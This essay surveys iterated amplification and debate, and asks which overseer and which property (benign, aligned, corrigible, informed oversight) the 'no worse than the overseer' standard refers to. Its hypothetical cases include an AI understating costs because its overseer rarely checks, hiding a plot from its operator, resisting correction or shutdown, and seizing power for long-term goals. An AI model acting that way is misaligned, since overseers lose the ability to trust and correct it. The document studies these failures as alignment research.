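# "No worse than the overseer": the standard for judging iterated amplification and debate

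## Amplification, debate and the standard they are judged by

Iterated amplification and debate are two methods for training AI systems on work that no person can check alone. Both keep a human as the source of the training signal and use AI to make the human a better judge. In amplification, the human consults many copies of an AI assistant before answering. In debate, the human listens to two AI systems argue against each other. Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed amplification and helped devise debate.

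Defenders of iterated amplification and debate often don't claim that the trained system will be right, only that it will be about as trustworthy as its overseer, the person (with or without AI help) whose judgement trains or evaluates it. Under this overseer standard, a mistake that the overseer would have made anyway does not count against the method.

### Work that nobody can check

A machine-learning system improves by following a training signal, a measure of how well it is doing. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where that signal can come from. A program can count the score in the board game Go. A person can supply the right labels for photographs, and can at least grade an attempt at driving. The paper calls other tasks "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a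 large computer network. One person can neither do such a task nor take in enough of it to grade someone else's attempt. Waiting for results is slow; in the paper's example of planning a transit system, evidence about the system's long-term health arrives ten years late.

In practice, developers fall back on a proxy, something easy to measure that usually correlates with what they want. Users' reported satisfaction may be a decent proxy for long-term benefit to society, but a system that optimises hard for it may earn higher ratings by keeping up false appearances or manipulating users than by benefiting anyone.

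Ajeya Cotra describes the resulting dilemma in *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a guest post on Christiano's scheme. A developer can reward a system for eventual outcomes, which lets it discover strategies no human would find but ties it to an imperfect proxy. Or the developer can train it to copy what a human expert would do. Cotra claims only that copying is much safer, and it limits the system to roughly human ability. Amplification is an attempt to exceed human ability using only this narrow, imitative kind of training.

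### Amplification and distillation

A person who cannot answer a large question can often split it into smaller ones. Christiano and colleagues give the example of deciding which of two designs for a public transit system is better. The human, H, asks an AI assistant, A, how useful each design would be, what each would cost in total, and what could go wrong with either. The question about cost splits again into construction, maintenance, and non-financial effects such as disruption during the work. Answering the construction question means finding comparable projects and estimating how this one differs from them. H then has to combine the answers, which takes arithmetic and also value judgements, such as which risks the city should accept.

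H working with many copies of A forms a slower but more capable decision-maker, written as Amplify(H, A) in the literature. Building it is the amplification step. In the next step, distillation, developers train a fast model to produce directly the answers that the slow system reached through consultation.

1. H receives a question, writes a subquestion, and reads the answer that a copy of A gives.
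2. H does this several times, then writes a final answer to the original question.
3. The developers train A on the question paired with H's final answer, so that A learns to give such answers in one step.
4. H takes up harder questions with the improved A, and the round begins again.

At the start A answers at random, so H ignores it and answers simple questions unaided. A learns to copy those answers. H can then use A for the simple parts of slightly harder questions, A learns the answers to those, and so on. The collaboration need not be efficient. Christiano and colleagues point out that even if ten copies together do only 10 per cent better than one, the group's answers are still a useful target for one copy to learn from.

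In theory, the group that A imitates can grow quickly. Suppose H consults two copies of A in each round, A starts out blank, and every distillation is perfect. After one round, A imitates one person. After two, it imitates a person with two assistants who are each as good as a person, so a group of three. After n rounds, it imitates a group of 2ⁿ − 1 people, which is a little over a million after twenty rounds.

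The trained model does not contain that group, however. Splitting the problem into subquestions serves only to generate training data, and the finished network may solve the problem quite differently. Christiano and colleagues count this as an advantage, because dividing interesting problems into independent pieces is often much less efficient than treating them whole. But it also means that H's approval of every step in the decomposition is not evidence about what goes on inside the model. This limitation may be more serious if developers distil by reward, training the model to maximise the amplified overseer's approval instead of to imitate the overseer's answers. The 2018 experiments used imitation, but the team suspected that many important applications would use reward.

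Those small experiments used five algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the shortest path between two points in a network of 64 points, and a hand-written program stood in for H. Amplification learned the puzzles almost as fast as ordinary training on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the program that split the questions, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of labelled examples. So the training loop can work without any outside measure of success. The team acknowledged that the puzzles did not show whether people can split up messy real tasks. According to OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), a plain-language account of the same work, the method assumes that a person can identify clear smaller components of a piece of a task and do very small instances of the task, such as spotting a suspicious line in a log file.

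For the scheme to be safe, it must also meet conditions that Cotra lists as seemingly necessary, though probably not sufficient. Among these, the amplification and distillation steps must each preserve alignment and must not introduce optimisation for anything the human does not want. If these conditions hold at every round, the hope is that the first overseer's good intentions carry through to the last model, though this inductive argument has its own difficulties.

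### HCH, the limit of the process

If the rounds went on forever and distillation lost nothing, A would answer any question exactly as H would answer it with A's help. Christiano named this idealised endpoint HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". In HCH, a person with a question can put subquestions to copies of themselves, each of whom can put further subquestions to further copies. In the transit case, one copy of H handles the comparison as a whole, another handles total cost, and a third, many levels down, looks up what a tunnel cost in another city. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes HCH as effectively "a massive tree of humans consulting each other to answer questions".

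Nobody can run HCH. Hubinger notes that reaching it by training would take infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite time. It serves instead as a fixed reference point. If HCH would be untrustworthy, even perfect training will not make amplification trustworthy. Hubinger is hopeful because the tree consists entirely of people, and developers have some control over what those people do. But HCH's alignment depends heavily on which humans are in the tree and what procedure they follow, and he grants that they might carry out a bad one by accident or on purpose.

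### Debate

Debate instead has two AI agents argue before a human judge. In the version that *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes, the agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks the winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, and the developers train both agents to win.

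"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a judge deciding where to go on vacation. One agent, Alice, proposes Alaska, and the other, Bob, proposes Bali. The judge likes the idea of somewhere warm and leans towards Bali. Alice then points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the judge switches to Alaska. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one agent expects that no further statement will change the judge's mind, and resigns. The judge might have felt sure and been wrong at two points along the way. The judge also never sees the full list of considerations (the beaches, the weather in February, Hawaii), because a strong opponent can be relied on to raise whichever one defeats the other's case.

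The debates take place during training. Afterwards a user can take an agent's opening answer without running a debate, on the theory that an agent trained to survive challenges will open with an answer that can survive them. The theory rests on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They treat whether this holds in a particular setting as an empirical question, though they also have theoretical results on how hard a question a limited judge could decide if both agents played perfectly. Neither agent has to lie, because the rules allow both to give the same answer, and the hope is that training leaves both trying to tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

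Amplification and debate are closely related, and Irving and colleagues arrived at debate while trying to understand amplification better. The judge in a debate does much the same job as H does when combining subanswers. The methods differ in who chooses what to examine. In amplification, H has to think of the right subquestion, which an independent copy of A then answers. In debate, the choice is made by an opponent with a strong incentive to find the weak point. An amplified human can therefore miss a flaw because nobody thought to ask about it, whereas a judge is more at risk of failing to appreciate a flaw that an agent points out.

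### What the overseer standard claims

Under the overseer standard, a scheme succeeds if its output is at least as trustworthy as its overseers. "No worse than the overseer" is a label for this position, not a quotation. Paul Christiano takes a similar position in *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, notes on an interview with him by the research group AI Impacts. He says the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long worked on the theory of AI alignment, defines success as guaranteeing that nobody ever creates an unaligned intelligence, while he wants to leave the next generation of intelligences in at least as good a position as humans were in when they built them.

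The standard compares the system with its overseer and sets no minimum for how good the overseer must be. Suppose that everyone who works on the transit question forgets to ask how years of roadworks will affect small shops, and the trained system recommends a design that ruins them. This is an inherited failure, because the overseers would have given the same bad advice. Suppose instead that the system has learned that H rarely checks maintenance estimates, and it understates them to make its preferred design look cheap. This is an introduced failure, one that the scheme adds, because no overseer wanted it or would have done it. A proponent who relies on the standard has to rule out introduced failures but may set inherited ones aside. The distinction can be hard to apply to debate. Irving and colleagues worry about a judge who already believes a falsehood and whom no argument will move.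 The false belief is the judge's own, but training to win gives the agents a reason to seek it out.

Much of what "trustworthy" means concerns what a system is trying to do. Three properties are relevant here, and none of them guarantees good judgement. Christiano told AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, that by alignment he means intent alignment, the property that an AI "is trying to do what you want it to do". Such an AI can still fail through ignorance or clumsiness, as a loyal assistant can. His early posts use a weaker pair of terms, calling a system malign if it is actively optimising for something bad and benign otherwise. A corrigible system cooperates with its overseer by being honest, volunteering relevant information and staying open to correction. Wei Dai, one of the scheme's most persistent critics, describes corrigibility in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*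 as roughly "being helpful to the user and keeping the user in control", and takes it to be what amplification has to preserve.

### Where the standard came from, and why counterexamples turn on it

Christiano worked out the approach in blog posts between 2016 and 2019. The debate paper appeared in May 2018 and the amplification paper that October. In March 2018, before either paper appeared, Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI wrote a critique, which MIRI later published with Christiano's replies interleaved. Yudkowsky's general objection was that the proposal had many free variables, and he could see no single way of setting them that made the whole scheme work. He said Christiano's answers tended to resolve one difficulty locally while making others worse.

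That same spring Christiano's *Prize for probable problems* offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. He already knew of many possible problems, so he wanted arguments that a problem would survive every natural attempt to fix it. The obstacles he thought might doom the approach included parts of human thinking that are too large to learn safely from a person but can't be split up safely, and "kinds of errors (or malign optimization) that are amplified by amplification". Wei Dai won half the money for points about the difficulty of learning corrigibility in small pieces.

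To meet such a challenge, an objector usually constructs a case in which the overseers are decent, everybody follows the procedure, and something terrible comes out. Whether the case refutes the scheme depends on what the overseers would have done without it. One contributor to the prize discussion, eric_langlois, argued that amplification easily turns into search, in which H asks what an action would lead to, asks how good that outcome is, and repeats. The search goes wrong if H misjudges some of the outcomes. A defender can answer that the system inherited the misjudgement from H. The objector can answer that H, working alone, would have considered a handful of options and probably never have met the one that H misjudges, whereas an amplified H considers thousands and picks whichever looks best. Both descriptions are accurate, but they give opposite verdicts because the defender compares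 the system with H judging that one outcome, and the objector compares it with H working alone.

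## Deciding who the overseer in the comparison is

The defender and the objector in that exchange each had a different overseer in mind. The word can refer to one person with an hour or a day, the same person with AI assistants, HCH, a large organisation, or an idealised person with unlimited time. A scheme can match one of these and fall well short of another, so anyone applying the overseer standard has to specify first which overseer they mean.

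### The candidates

The easiest overseer to define is one person with limited time. In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018), William Saunders describes an overseer who has between 15 minutes and a day for each input, reads as much of it as the time allows, and delegates the rest. Such people exist, so developers can watch them work and compare the system's performance with theirs. But developers want these schemes for tasks that one person can't do, and on those tasks a system needs very little competence to be "no worse than one person working for a day".

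The overseer who supplies the training signal is a person with AI assistants. This overseer changes from round to round, because the assistants are copies of the previous round's model. If a fault enters the model in round four, it is part of the overseer by round five, and comparing the model only with that round's overseer will not count the fault against it. Evaluators therefore have to trace the comparison back to the unaided human at the start.

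HCH does not drift in this way. Christiano offered it as the best way he knew to define "a human's enlightened judgment" precisely, though he granted that it had plenty of problems. Its power depends on details such as how long each copy thinks and whether copies can share notes. In one discussion, someone asked what a small version with ten levels could do if each person had a day and could put ten subquestions to the next level. That is about 1.1 billion days of work, or three million years. A defender of HCH guessed that this was roughly enough to get from no calculus to general relativity, but added that most people were less optimistic.

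The definition of HCH can also fail to determine a single answer. If each copy passes its question on unchanged, any answer satisfies the definition. One sceptic imagined an HCH that returns a message which brainwashes its reader into returning the same message. Defenders of HCH accept that the definition allows more than one solution in such cases, and that somebody would have to rule out the bad ones separately.

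A large organisation can be untrustworthy even when its staff are trustworthy, although it may look like a more realistic stand-in for HCH. Christiano wrote in the comments on *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* that "a giant organization made of aligned agents can be unaligned."

The idealised person is the most flattering version of the overseer. Wei Dai's example is a computer emulation of a human brain in a familiar and supportive virtual environment, where nobody powerful can manipulate it. Another researcher objected that sheltered people can misjudge things they have never experienced. For example, the writer Christopher Hitchens defended waterboarding as an interrogation technique until he underwent it. Christiano answered that idealised people could choose any experience they thought would improve their views, and the objector accepted this. An idealised person might also conclude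 that they were living in a simulation and behave differently, or might favour their own interests over those of the real person they stand for. Nobody can run this comparison, so it can help define a goal but can't show that a particular system has reached it.

Whether a fault counts as inherited depends on the baseline. In the transit example, the overlooked harm to small shops is inherited if the baseline is one planner with an hour, who would probably miss it too. An HCH in which one copy only lists the people who lose from construction would probably catch it, so the system falls short of that baseline.

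The verdicts reverse in eric_langlois's search case. An HCH that searched the same route plans would also recommend the one that H wrongly admires, so the system passes against HCH but fails against the single planner. A more powerful baseline is therefore not always stricter, and a proponent who can switch baselines between objections can excuse both faults.

### The people who train it and the people who use it

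All these baselines treat the overseer as a single party. In a discussion with Wei Dai and others, Christiano pointed out that humans have two roles in amplification. Trainers supply examples of corrigible reasoning, which the scheme needs only because nobody understands such reasoning well enough to write it down. If theorists at MIRI or elsewhere wrote it down, the scheme would not need trainers. Users come later, when the system's job is to help them get what they really want.

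Trainers' flaws and users' flaws call for different treatment. Developers can select and train the trainers, and can arrange the work to tolerate their remaining flaws, but they can't replace users with better-behaved people, because the system is there to serve the users' wishes.

Christiano usually imagines the overseer and user as something like an engineer at Google and a visitor to google.com. He expects the system to be imperfectly corrigible to the visitor because the engineers' motives are imperfect, and he compares this to people's relationship with other technologies.

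Dai found this hard to reconcile with Christiano's earlier writing on corrigibility, which mentioned only one human, who trained the AI, kept control of it and supplied its preferences. One of Christiano's arguments seemed to depend on one person filling all these roles. Christiano had argued that an AI that roughly shares its overseer's preferences will want to match them better, because the overseer would want it to, so small errors should shrink over time. Dai asked whether the engineer trains the AI to be corrigible to herself, so that it helps visitors only because she wants it to, or trains it to serve a generic user whose place a real user later takes. If it was the second, Dai wanted to know whether the argument about shrinking errors still held.

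In Christiano's description, the overseer trains a system that answers questions and is corrigible to whoever asks them. Developers then build an agent that acts on the system's answers to questions like "What should the agent do to be corrigible to Alice, the customer it is working for?" The overseer also asks such questions during training, so the system doesn't get a new kind of user afterwards.

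Dai pointed out that Alice gets something weaker than the overseer does. The system will refuse if she asks for its source code or for help breaking into a bank. It also won't let her modify it or shut it down, although "corrigible" originally described an AI that does not resist modification or shutdown. Dai wondered why Christiano didn't simply call the system helpful to the extent that Google's policies allow.

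A system can be as trustworthy as the engineer who trained it and still steer Alice, a user, towards whatever makes money for the engineer's employer. It meets the standard when compared with the engineer, but not when compared with what Alice would have chosen for herself. If the engineer is the overseer, meeting the standard should reassure Alice only as far as she would have trusted the engineer.

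### Thinking for as long as it takes

Amplification joins many short stretches of thought, so a natural upper limit is one person thinking for a very long time. In a simplified picture where each round at most doubles the thinking time, one day becomes at most 8,192 days, or about 22 years, after thirteen rounds.

Yudkowsky illustrated this limit with an example from Go. Suppose that a neural network finds somewhat better moves the longer it runs. Someone trains a second network to jump straight to the state that the first reaches after 100 steps, continues from there, and repeats. If the original network stops improving or settles on a wrong evaluation, the procedure will not correct it. AlphaGo, the Go program that Christiano used as a model for amplification, avoids the problem because the rules of the game determine who has won. Yudkowsky argued that amplification has no such outside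 check, so it can get only as far as the system being amplified could get on its own if it ran indefinitely.

Christiano agreed that amplification does not work better than "let the human think for arbitrarily long." He did not find this a strong objection, because he expected that people would eventually converge on good enough answers to the questions humanity faces, even if each person had only a short time.

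One supporter of the approach has put numbers on this kind of hope. The supporter assumes that someone with an IQ of 180 who knows only arithmetic could prove Fermat's last theorem in 2,000 years, and that a person can do in 100 years what someone 20 points higher can do in one. On these assumptions, a person with an IQ of 120 could prove it in two billion years. The calculation is no evidence for the assumptions, but it shows what a believer has to accept, which is that above some threshold of ability, more time can always make up for less talent. Christiano thinks most humans are above the threshold and chimpanzees are below it.

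Defining the overseer as a person with unlimited time to think sets a high standard for competence, but it assumes that the person's values would stay good. Nobody has observed how ten thousand years of thinking would affect them, so a system that matched such an overseer might match someone whose values had gone badly wrong.

Yudkowsky was fairly comfortable with one version of the long-thinking baseline. He believed that a civilisation of long-lived Paul Christianos could do good things. But he understood the realistic version of the scheme to be quite different, while warning that he might be misreading it. In that version each simulated person works for a single day, since developers could not collect enough month-long examples to train on. The people are also less able than average. Yudkowsky thought that imitating even them faithfully would take a very powerful AI. He was not sure that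 any number of people with an IQ of 90, each living for one day, would ever invent fire or the wheel. (He also doubted that the good intentions of each would carry over to the whole, which is a separate objection about composition.)

Christiano proposed to settle the matter by finding simple, concrete tasks on which their intuitions differed and running the experiment. He thought they disagreed about whether intellectual work can be split up. If it can, a billion people working for one day each and one person working for a billion days are roughly the same baseline. If it can't, the upper limit in Christiano's concession is far above anything the one-day workers could reach, and a scheme that matched those workers would not deserve the confidence people place in the person with a billion days.

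### An overseer made weaker on purpose

Christiano prefers to make the scheme secure by using an even weaker overseer. A cleverly built message, perhaps a misleading argument or a threat, might turn a human overseer against the project. As part of what he calls security amplification, he would therefore show each copy of the overseer only questions so simple that developers can check in advance that they are harmless. This "impoverished overseer" can respond only to the billion most common queries.

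Saunders calls this low-bandwidth oversight, in contrast to the high-bandwidth overseer, who has up to a day to read. Christiano had guessed that a set of 10⁸ possible inputs would probably be safe and a set of 10³⁰ probably would not. Saunders converts those figures to a limit of between two and seven words, assuming a vocabulary of 10,000 words. With a set that small, developers could record the human's answer to every possible input and replace the human with the resulting table.

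Some skills are lost this way, and Christiano's example is translation. No copy of the overseer looks at the whole sentence, so quality falls, and after enough rounds the system may know no French and be able only to suggest using a dictionary. He accepted this loss on the condition that enough copies working together could still become arbitrarily smart, and that the system could learn to safely use outside expertise, such as human translators.

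He also thought that some lost abilities might be recovered in another way. He had played three rounds of a game in which two debaters argue about what a picture shows, making ever simpler claims until they disagree about a single pixel, which the judge may look at. He came to believe that the honest side could win quite easily. Three informal rounds are weak evidence, and the procedure is very different from how a person recognises a cat.

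Dai argues in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* that the loss would extend beyond translation. People may also need to see a whole request to use their skill at understanding it and at being helpful without taking over. An overseer who had learned these skills in fragments would take requests too literally, often without noticing that they were ambiguous. The system would also have trouble learning from outside experts, because consulting them in large chunks risks corrupting them, while consulting them in small chunks loses the information again. Christiano replied that he would count a misread request as a failure of competence rather than of cooperation. He hoped that an overseer who began poor at modelling users would improve as amplification went on.

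"No worse" still has a clear meaning here only if the overseer in the comparison is the impoverished one. This baseline is in one respect more precise than the others, because developers could in principle inspect a finite table of answers entry by entry, which they can't do with a person who has a day to think. But a system can be no worse than the table and much worse than the person who filled it in, certainly at translating and, if Dai is right, at understanding what people want. The claim stays true of that person only if it is limited to intentions, meaning that the system is no more likely than they are to work against the user. Saunders, who reads Christiano in much this way, lists an agent that can directly solve every problem a human can among the things the approach does not claim to deliver.

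Much of amplification's appeal comes from the picture of a sensible person consulting other sensible people. According to Saunders, the low-bandwidth version can no longer be described as an AI that learns to reason from humans, because humans would first have to work out explicit rules of reasoning for the AI to learn. He warns against finding the high-bandwidth version plausible and then counting Christiano's optimism as further support, because that optimism was mainly about the low-bandwidth version. The high-bandwidth version also has its own security problem, since one corrupted copy can corrupt the others.

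### What a proposal has to state

A proposal should answer these questions about its overseer, and its defenders should keep to the same answers from one objection to the next.

- Who is the overseer, and how did the developers choose and train them?
- How long does the overseer have for each question, and how much of the material do they see at once?
- What help do they have? If the assistants are earlier versions of the model, how does the comparison lead back to the unaided human?
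- Whose wishes does the finished system serve, and when do the wishes of the trainers or their employer come first?
- Does the comparison put the overseer in front of the options that the system found, or leave them alone with the original question?
- Which parts of the overseer are idealised, and what evidence connects the ideal to people whom the developers can actually hire?

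## Deciding what must be preserved: benign, aligned or corrigible

After choosing the overseer, developers have to decide in what respect the system must match that overseer. They hope to preserve some form of good conduct from round to round, rather than general ability, because they want a system that can do more than any one overseer. Christiano has described this good conduct in several ways. In 2016 and early 2017 he wrote about "benign" agents. In June 2017 he said that he should have been arguing for corrigibility, and in April 2018 he defined alignment by what a system is trying to do. He also developed a requirement about what the overseer knows. A system can meet one of these conditions and fail another, and each allows different mistakes.

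### Benign

A system is malign only if it actively optimises for something bad, so a benign one can still do enormous damage through incompetence. One of his examples is a benign AI that blows up the world.

Wei Dai raised a harder case, an AI that leads its human controller to false philosophical conclusions, including conclusions about the controller's own values, either by its own actions or by letting through messages from hostile AIs. Dai thought such an AI clearly could not count as benign. Christiano disagreed. He answered that a window is benign, but it won't protect you from seeing something that drives you crazy. He would also call an AI benign if it is trying to help its users think in the way they prefer, even if the thinking goes wrong. He added that if users would rather not think the matter through alongside an AI now, a benign AI would try to keep open their option to think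 it through later.

A system that is benign in the weak sense may still misunderstand its instructions, lack crucial facts, make moral mistakes or accidentally build a dangerous successor. It may also be useless. A window is benign in this sense because it isn't optimising for anything. Christiano uses the word more strongly in *Corrigibility* (2017), where he writes that a benign agent "optimizes in accordance with our preferences", a definition that excludes a window. Developers need evidence that a system isn't working against its overseers to support the weaker claim, and evidence that it is working for them to support the stronger one.

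Christiano also required a benign policy to be benign on every input. A policy is the rule by which a system turns whatever it sees into an action. Suppose a system serves its user faithfully on 999,999 questions in a million and works against them on the other one. A tester who picks questions at random will probably never find the bad question. But an adversary will look for it, and any training process that pushes hard for a person's approval will in effect search for it too, because such training tends to find the odd cases where that person's judgement breaks down. Christiano's example is an agent that fails whenever it sees the phrase "not playing solitaire". The phrase is rare in ordinary use, but anyone who knows about it can type it every time. He therefore preferred to measure security by how hard it is to find a bad input rather than by how common bad inputs are.

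The strict definition also separates two problems that need different remedies, which Christiano calls reliability and security. Reliability is the problem if one trained system in a hundred is malign and the rest are benign on every input. Developers can then train three systems and take a majority vote, so that two benign systems outvote a malign one. Voting doesn't help with security, where every system fails on the same question.

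No human meets this definition, because anyone can be tricked or threatened into doing harm, and Christiano notes that a system trained to imitate people will pick up the same weaknesses. Requiring a system to be benign on every input is therefore stricter than the overseer standard, which requires only that the system be no easier to subvert than its overseer. Christiano tried to close this gap with security amplification, which limits how much information each overseer sees at once.

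### Trying to do what the overseer wants

In 2018 Christiano explained that an AI trying to do what its operator wants can make several kinds of mistakes and still be intent-aligned. Like a loyal assistant, it can misunderstand an instruction, overlook a side effect because it doesn't know enough about the world, or notice the side effect without realising that the operator would object. It might even build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one.

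Christiano intends "what H wants" in the *de dicto* sense, so A is aligned if it is trying to do whatever H wants, even if it is wrong about what that is. Suppose A goes to buy apples for H because it thinks H likes them, when H in fact prefers oranges. A is still aligned in this sense. It would not be aligned on the *de re* reading, which looks at the particular thing A is trying to do, because H doesn't want apples. An aligned A should also try to handle its uncertainty as H would want. It should ask H about apples and oranges if the choice matters enough to justify the interruption, though it may misjudge that too.

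Dai had understood the phrase the other way. To him, an AI that did something terrible because it had modelled him wrongly was "trying to do something that I don't want it to do". They discussed an AI that runs detailed simulations of suffering minds because it has not noticed that this is wrong. Christiano called that a moral error by an aligned AI. He contrasted it with an AI that secretly plots to kill everyone, which is unaligned because it knows its operator would object and hides the plot for that reason.

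Others use "alignment" for a more demanding property. Rob Bensinger of MIRI describes the alignment problem as finding a way to use very capable AI for at least some ambitious tasks without inadvertently causing anything terrible by the operator's own explicit and implicit preferences. He thinks that if developers get alignment right but make a moral mistake by their own standards, the mistake should not automatically lead to catastrophe. Christiano finds this too broad to define a field of research, because if alignment covered everything needed for good outcomes, it would include learning enough physics to avoid a disastrous experiment. When a proponent says that amplification preserves alignment in Christiano's sense, a reader who assumes Bensinger's sense will take it as a much stronger claim than the proponent intended.

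Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, explained the appeal of the narrower definition by comparing two ways of dividing up the work. Researchers can define the behaviour they want and then find a way to produce it, in which case a failure at either step can be disastrous. Or they can build a system that is trying to do what people want and then make it competent enough to succeed. Shah prefers the second approach because he thinks it puts most of the danger in the motivation step. A well-motivated system will still make mistakes, but he considers those much less likely to cause human extinction. Dai found the division useful but disputed that the urgent problems all fall on the motivation side.

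Someone with good intentions can still make serious mistakes. Another participant in these discussions, zhukeepa, illustrated this with a friend who was awkward on dates and read clever replies from slips of paper whenever he was lost for words. It was easy to tell him to stop using the slips, but much harder to explain what was wrong with them so that he would avoid the next mistake of the same type. zhukeepa feared that an AI assistant with good motives and an alien way of understanding people would make mistakes like this in every area of life, and that some of them would be catastrophic. Christiano thought that such catastrophes would be rare.

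Asking what would happen if the system learned more helps to decide which side of the division a fault belongs on. The assistant who buys apples will buy oranges once it knows H better, but the system in the transit example that understates maintenance costs because H rarely checks them will understate them more skilfully. The method doesn't work at very low levels of ability. Christiano says that if an assistant can't recognise H or communicate with H, it may not be meaningful to ask whether it is aligned.

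### Corrigibility

Christiano's idea of corrigibility covers much more than accepting modification or an off switch. A corrigible AI, in his sense, helps him find out whether he built the right AI and correct any mistakes, stay informed about what the AI is doing, make better decisions, clarify his preferences, and keep effective control of his resources. It should also help ensure that his AI systems keep doing all this.

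Christiano does not expect developers to need a special mechanism for the off switch. The agents he has in mind consider the overseer's short-term preferences, and an overseer who presses "off" wants the agent to turn off. An agent needs only a crude model of people to predict this, or to predict that they don't want to be lied to. Yudkowsky suggested that such predictions seem easy only to humans. Christiano replied that judging whether a proposed plan would mislead somebody is objectively a fairly easy problem, compared with inventing the deceptive plan.

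An agent might also cooperate because it shares the overseer's long-term values and thinks that cooperation serves them. Christiano considers this much more fragile, because if the agent's values differ slightly from the overseer's, the two become adversaries and the agent has a reason to resist correction.

Corrigibility mattered so much to Christiano because he expected it to make small errors shrink over time, even when one AI builds the next. Most agents would choose successors that share their own preferences, so if one of them misunderstands what the overseer wants, the error persists or grows. A corrigible agent would choose successors that share the *overseer's* preferences. Christiano compares the usual view of AI development to walking along a balance beam, where any slip is fatal, and his own view to walking along the bottom of a ravine, where developers need only start somewhere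 in the ravine.

That is why he wrote in *Corrigibility* that he "should actually have been arguing for corrigibility rather than benignity" in his earlier posts on amplification. If small errors correct themselves, a good enough definition will do, and evaluators can look for distinct failures without worrying about slow drift. He hoped that showing that each round preserves corrigibility would be enough to get aligned behaviour in the end. He called this account "still not quite right and not at all formal".

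A corrigible system may still be ignorant, misread a request or make a moral mistake. Dai had taken the long list of helpful properties to imply at least near-human skill at understanding people, and his argument in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* relied on this. Christiano then explained that he had meant systems that help "to the best of their abilities", with no minimum level of ability. Dai added a note to his post saying that he and Christiano were using "corrigibility" differently. In Christiano's sense, a corrigible AI could accidentally build an unaligned successor while trying to build one that its overseer could correct. zhukeepa objected that an AI can't consult its overseer about a momentous decision unless it recognises the decision as momentous. Christiano thought this would be fairly easy in most cases, since it takes little wisdom to notice that an agreement binding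 all your future behaviour is a big deal.

Christiano's intuition is that a corrigible system is always aligned, but an aligned system need not be corrigible. An AI that pursued his long-term values effectively might take power away from him in the short term, to expand faster or to keep him safe. He might eventually approve of the results, but he would have lost the ability to stop the AI.

His other example is a problem for the overseer standard. If developers train an AI to imitate a person who is simply trying to get what they want, the AI won't be corrigible, because most people don't welcome having their goals corrected by someone else. A system can therefore have motives just as good as its overseer's and still resist control. Developers who want corrigibility have to ask their trainers to demonstrate it, and judge the system against how the trainers behave in that role.

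Corrigibility also has a drawback that the other properties don't. A commenter on *Corrigibility* pointed out that if humans can always override an AI, they can override any promise it makes, so other AIs have no more reason to trust it than to trust its owner. Two parties who want an AI to enforce a treaty can't let either one correct it. One suggestion was to make such an AI corrigible by a court, but it would have to be a court that both parties trust, and how to build one is an open question.

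### Whether the overseer knows what the system knows

Benign, aligned and corrigible all describe a system's motives. But overseers train a system by judging its work, and their good motives don't help if they can't tell good work from bad. Christiano calls this the problem of informed oversight. To reward a system properly, the overseer should know everything the system knows that is relevant to how good its action is.

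He later used "universality" for a general form of the requirement. Roughly, a process that answers questions is universal if it is better informed than any simpler computation it has to assess. In amplification, the process is H with many assistants, and the computation is the model they are training. Because nobody can list what a neural network knows, Christiano has an observer attribute beliefs to it in any reasonable way, then ask whether learning of those beliefs would be a reason to revise the overseer's answer. If it never would be, the overseer knows what the network knows.

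Christiano describes a case that shows how this differs from a test of motives. An AI recommends a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with an argument about physics that no human can follow. Suppose the AI is sincerely trying to give its overseers the accelerator they want. Both the AI and the overseers then pass any test of motives, but the AI knows something about the design that the overseers don't. They can approve the design and see whether the consequences are good, or they can refuse because they don't understand it. If they always refuse, they permanently give up a large range of useful things that AI could do.

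The overseers would face the same choice if the AI were malign and had hidden a flaw in the design behind an equally obscure argument. Because the two arguments would look alike to them, they would have no basis for rewarding one and penalising the other. Without the knowledge test, developers may therefore have a correct definition of good motives but no way to tell whether the system has them by looking at its work.

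This requirement allows the overseer and the system to share a mistake. If neither could have predicted that the ground under a planned tunnel would subside, an overseer who approves the plan still meets the requirement. If the model's calculations reflect the danger but H never learns of it, the overseer fails, even if the model left it out only because it predicted that H wouldn't be interested. Even an overseer who understands every consequence of a plan may approve it for bad reasons.

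It is not clear that amplification can meet the requirement. Christiano's methods for making overseers harder to trick don't remove the requirement, because the overseer still has to judge the new model's work during distillation. The requirement looks especially demanding for an impoverished overseer, because copies of a person who each see only a few words would together have to know everything relevant that a large network has learned.

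### Attempts at sharper definitions

Christiano called his own definition of alignment "extremely imprecise", though he expected it to correspond to some more exact concept. One difficulty is the word "trying", because a system may not be trying to achieve what its developers trained it to achieve. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, but most people are not trying to maximise their number of descendants. He considered "what H wants" even more problematic.

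Dai worried that the vagueness would cause real trouble, for instance if policymakers heard "this approach can achieve alignment" and took it to cover more than Christiano meant. He proposed calling an AI X per cent aligned if, with unlimited computing power, it would achieve X per cent of the greatest value physically possible. Christiano objected that nobody will run such an AI. The errors they had been discussing came from the limited accuracy of an AI's model of its user, and unlimited computing power would remove most of them. He suggested calling Dai's property "asymptotic" alignment and using "alignment" alone for systems as people actually build them.

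Christiano put the odds at about 50–50 that there is a clean concept of corrigibility that can be stated in advance and is important for analysing AI systems. Yudkowsky thought that developers shouldn't rely on corrigibility unless it was simple enough to formalise and check, because a system that seemed corrigible when weak might reinterpret the principle as it became more intelligent. Christiano expected corrigibility to shape how the system reasoned, rather than to be a principle the system would reconsider. He conceded that a system learning corrigibility from examples can fail to learn it reliably, and that corrigibility doesn't protect against that failure.

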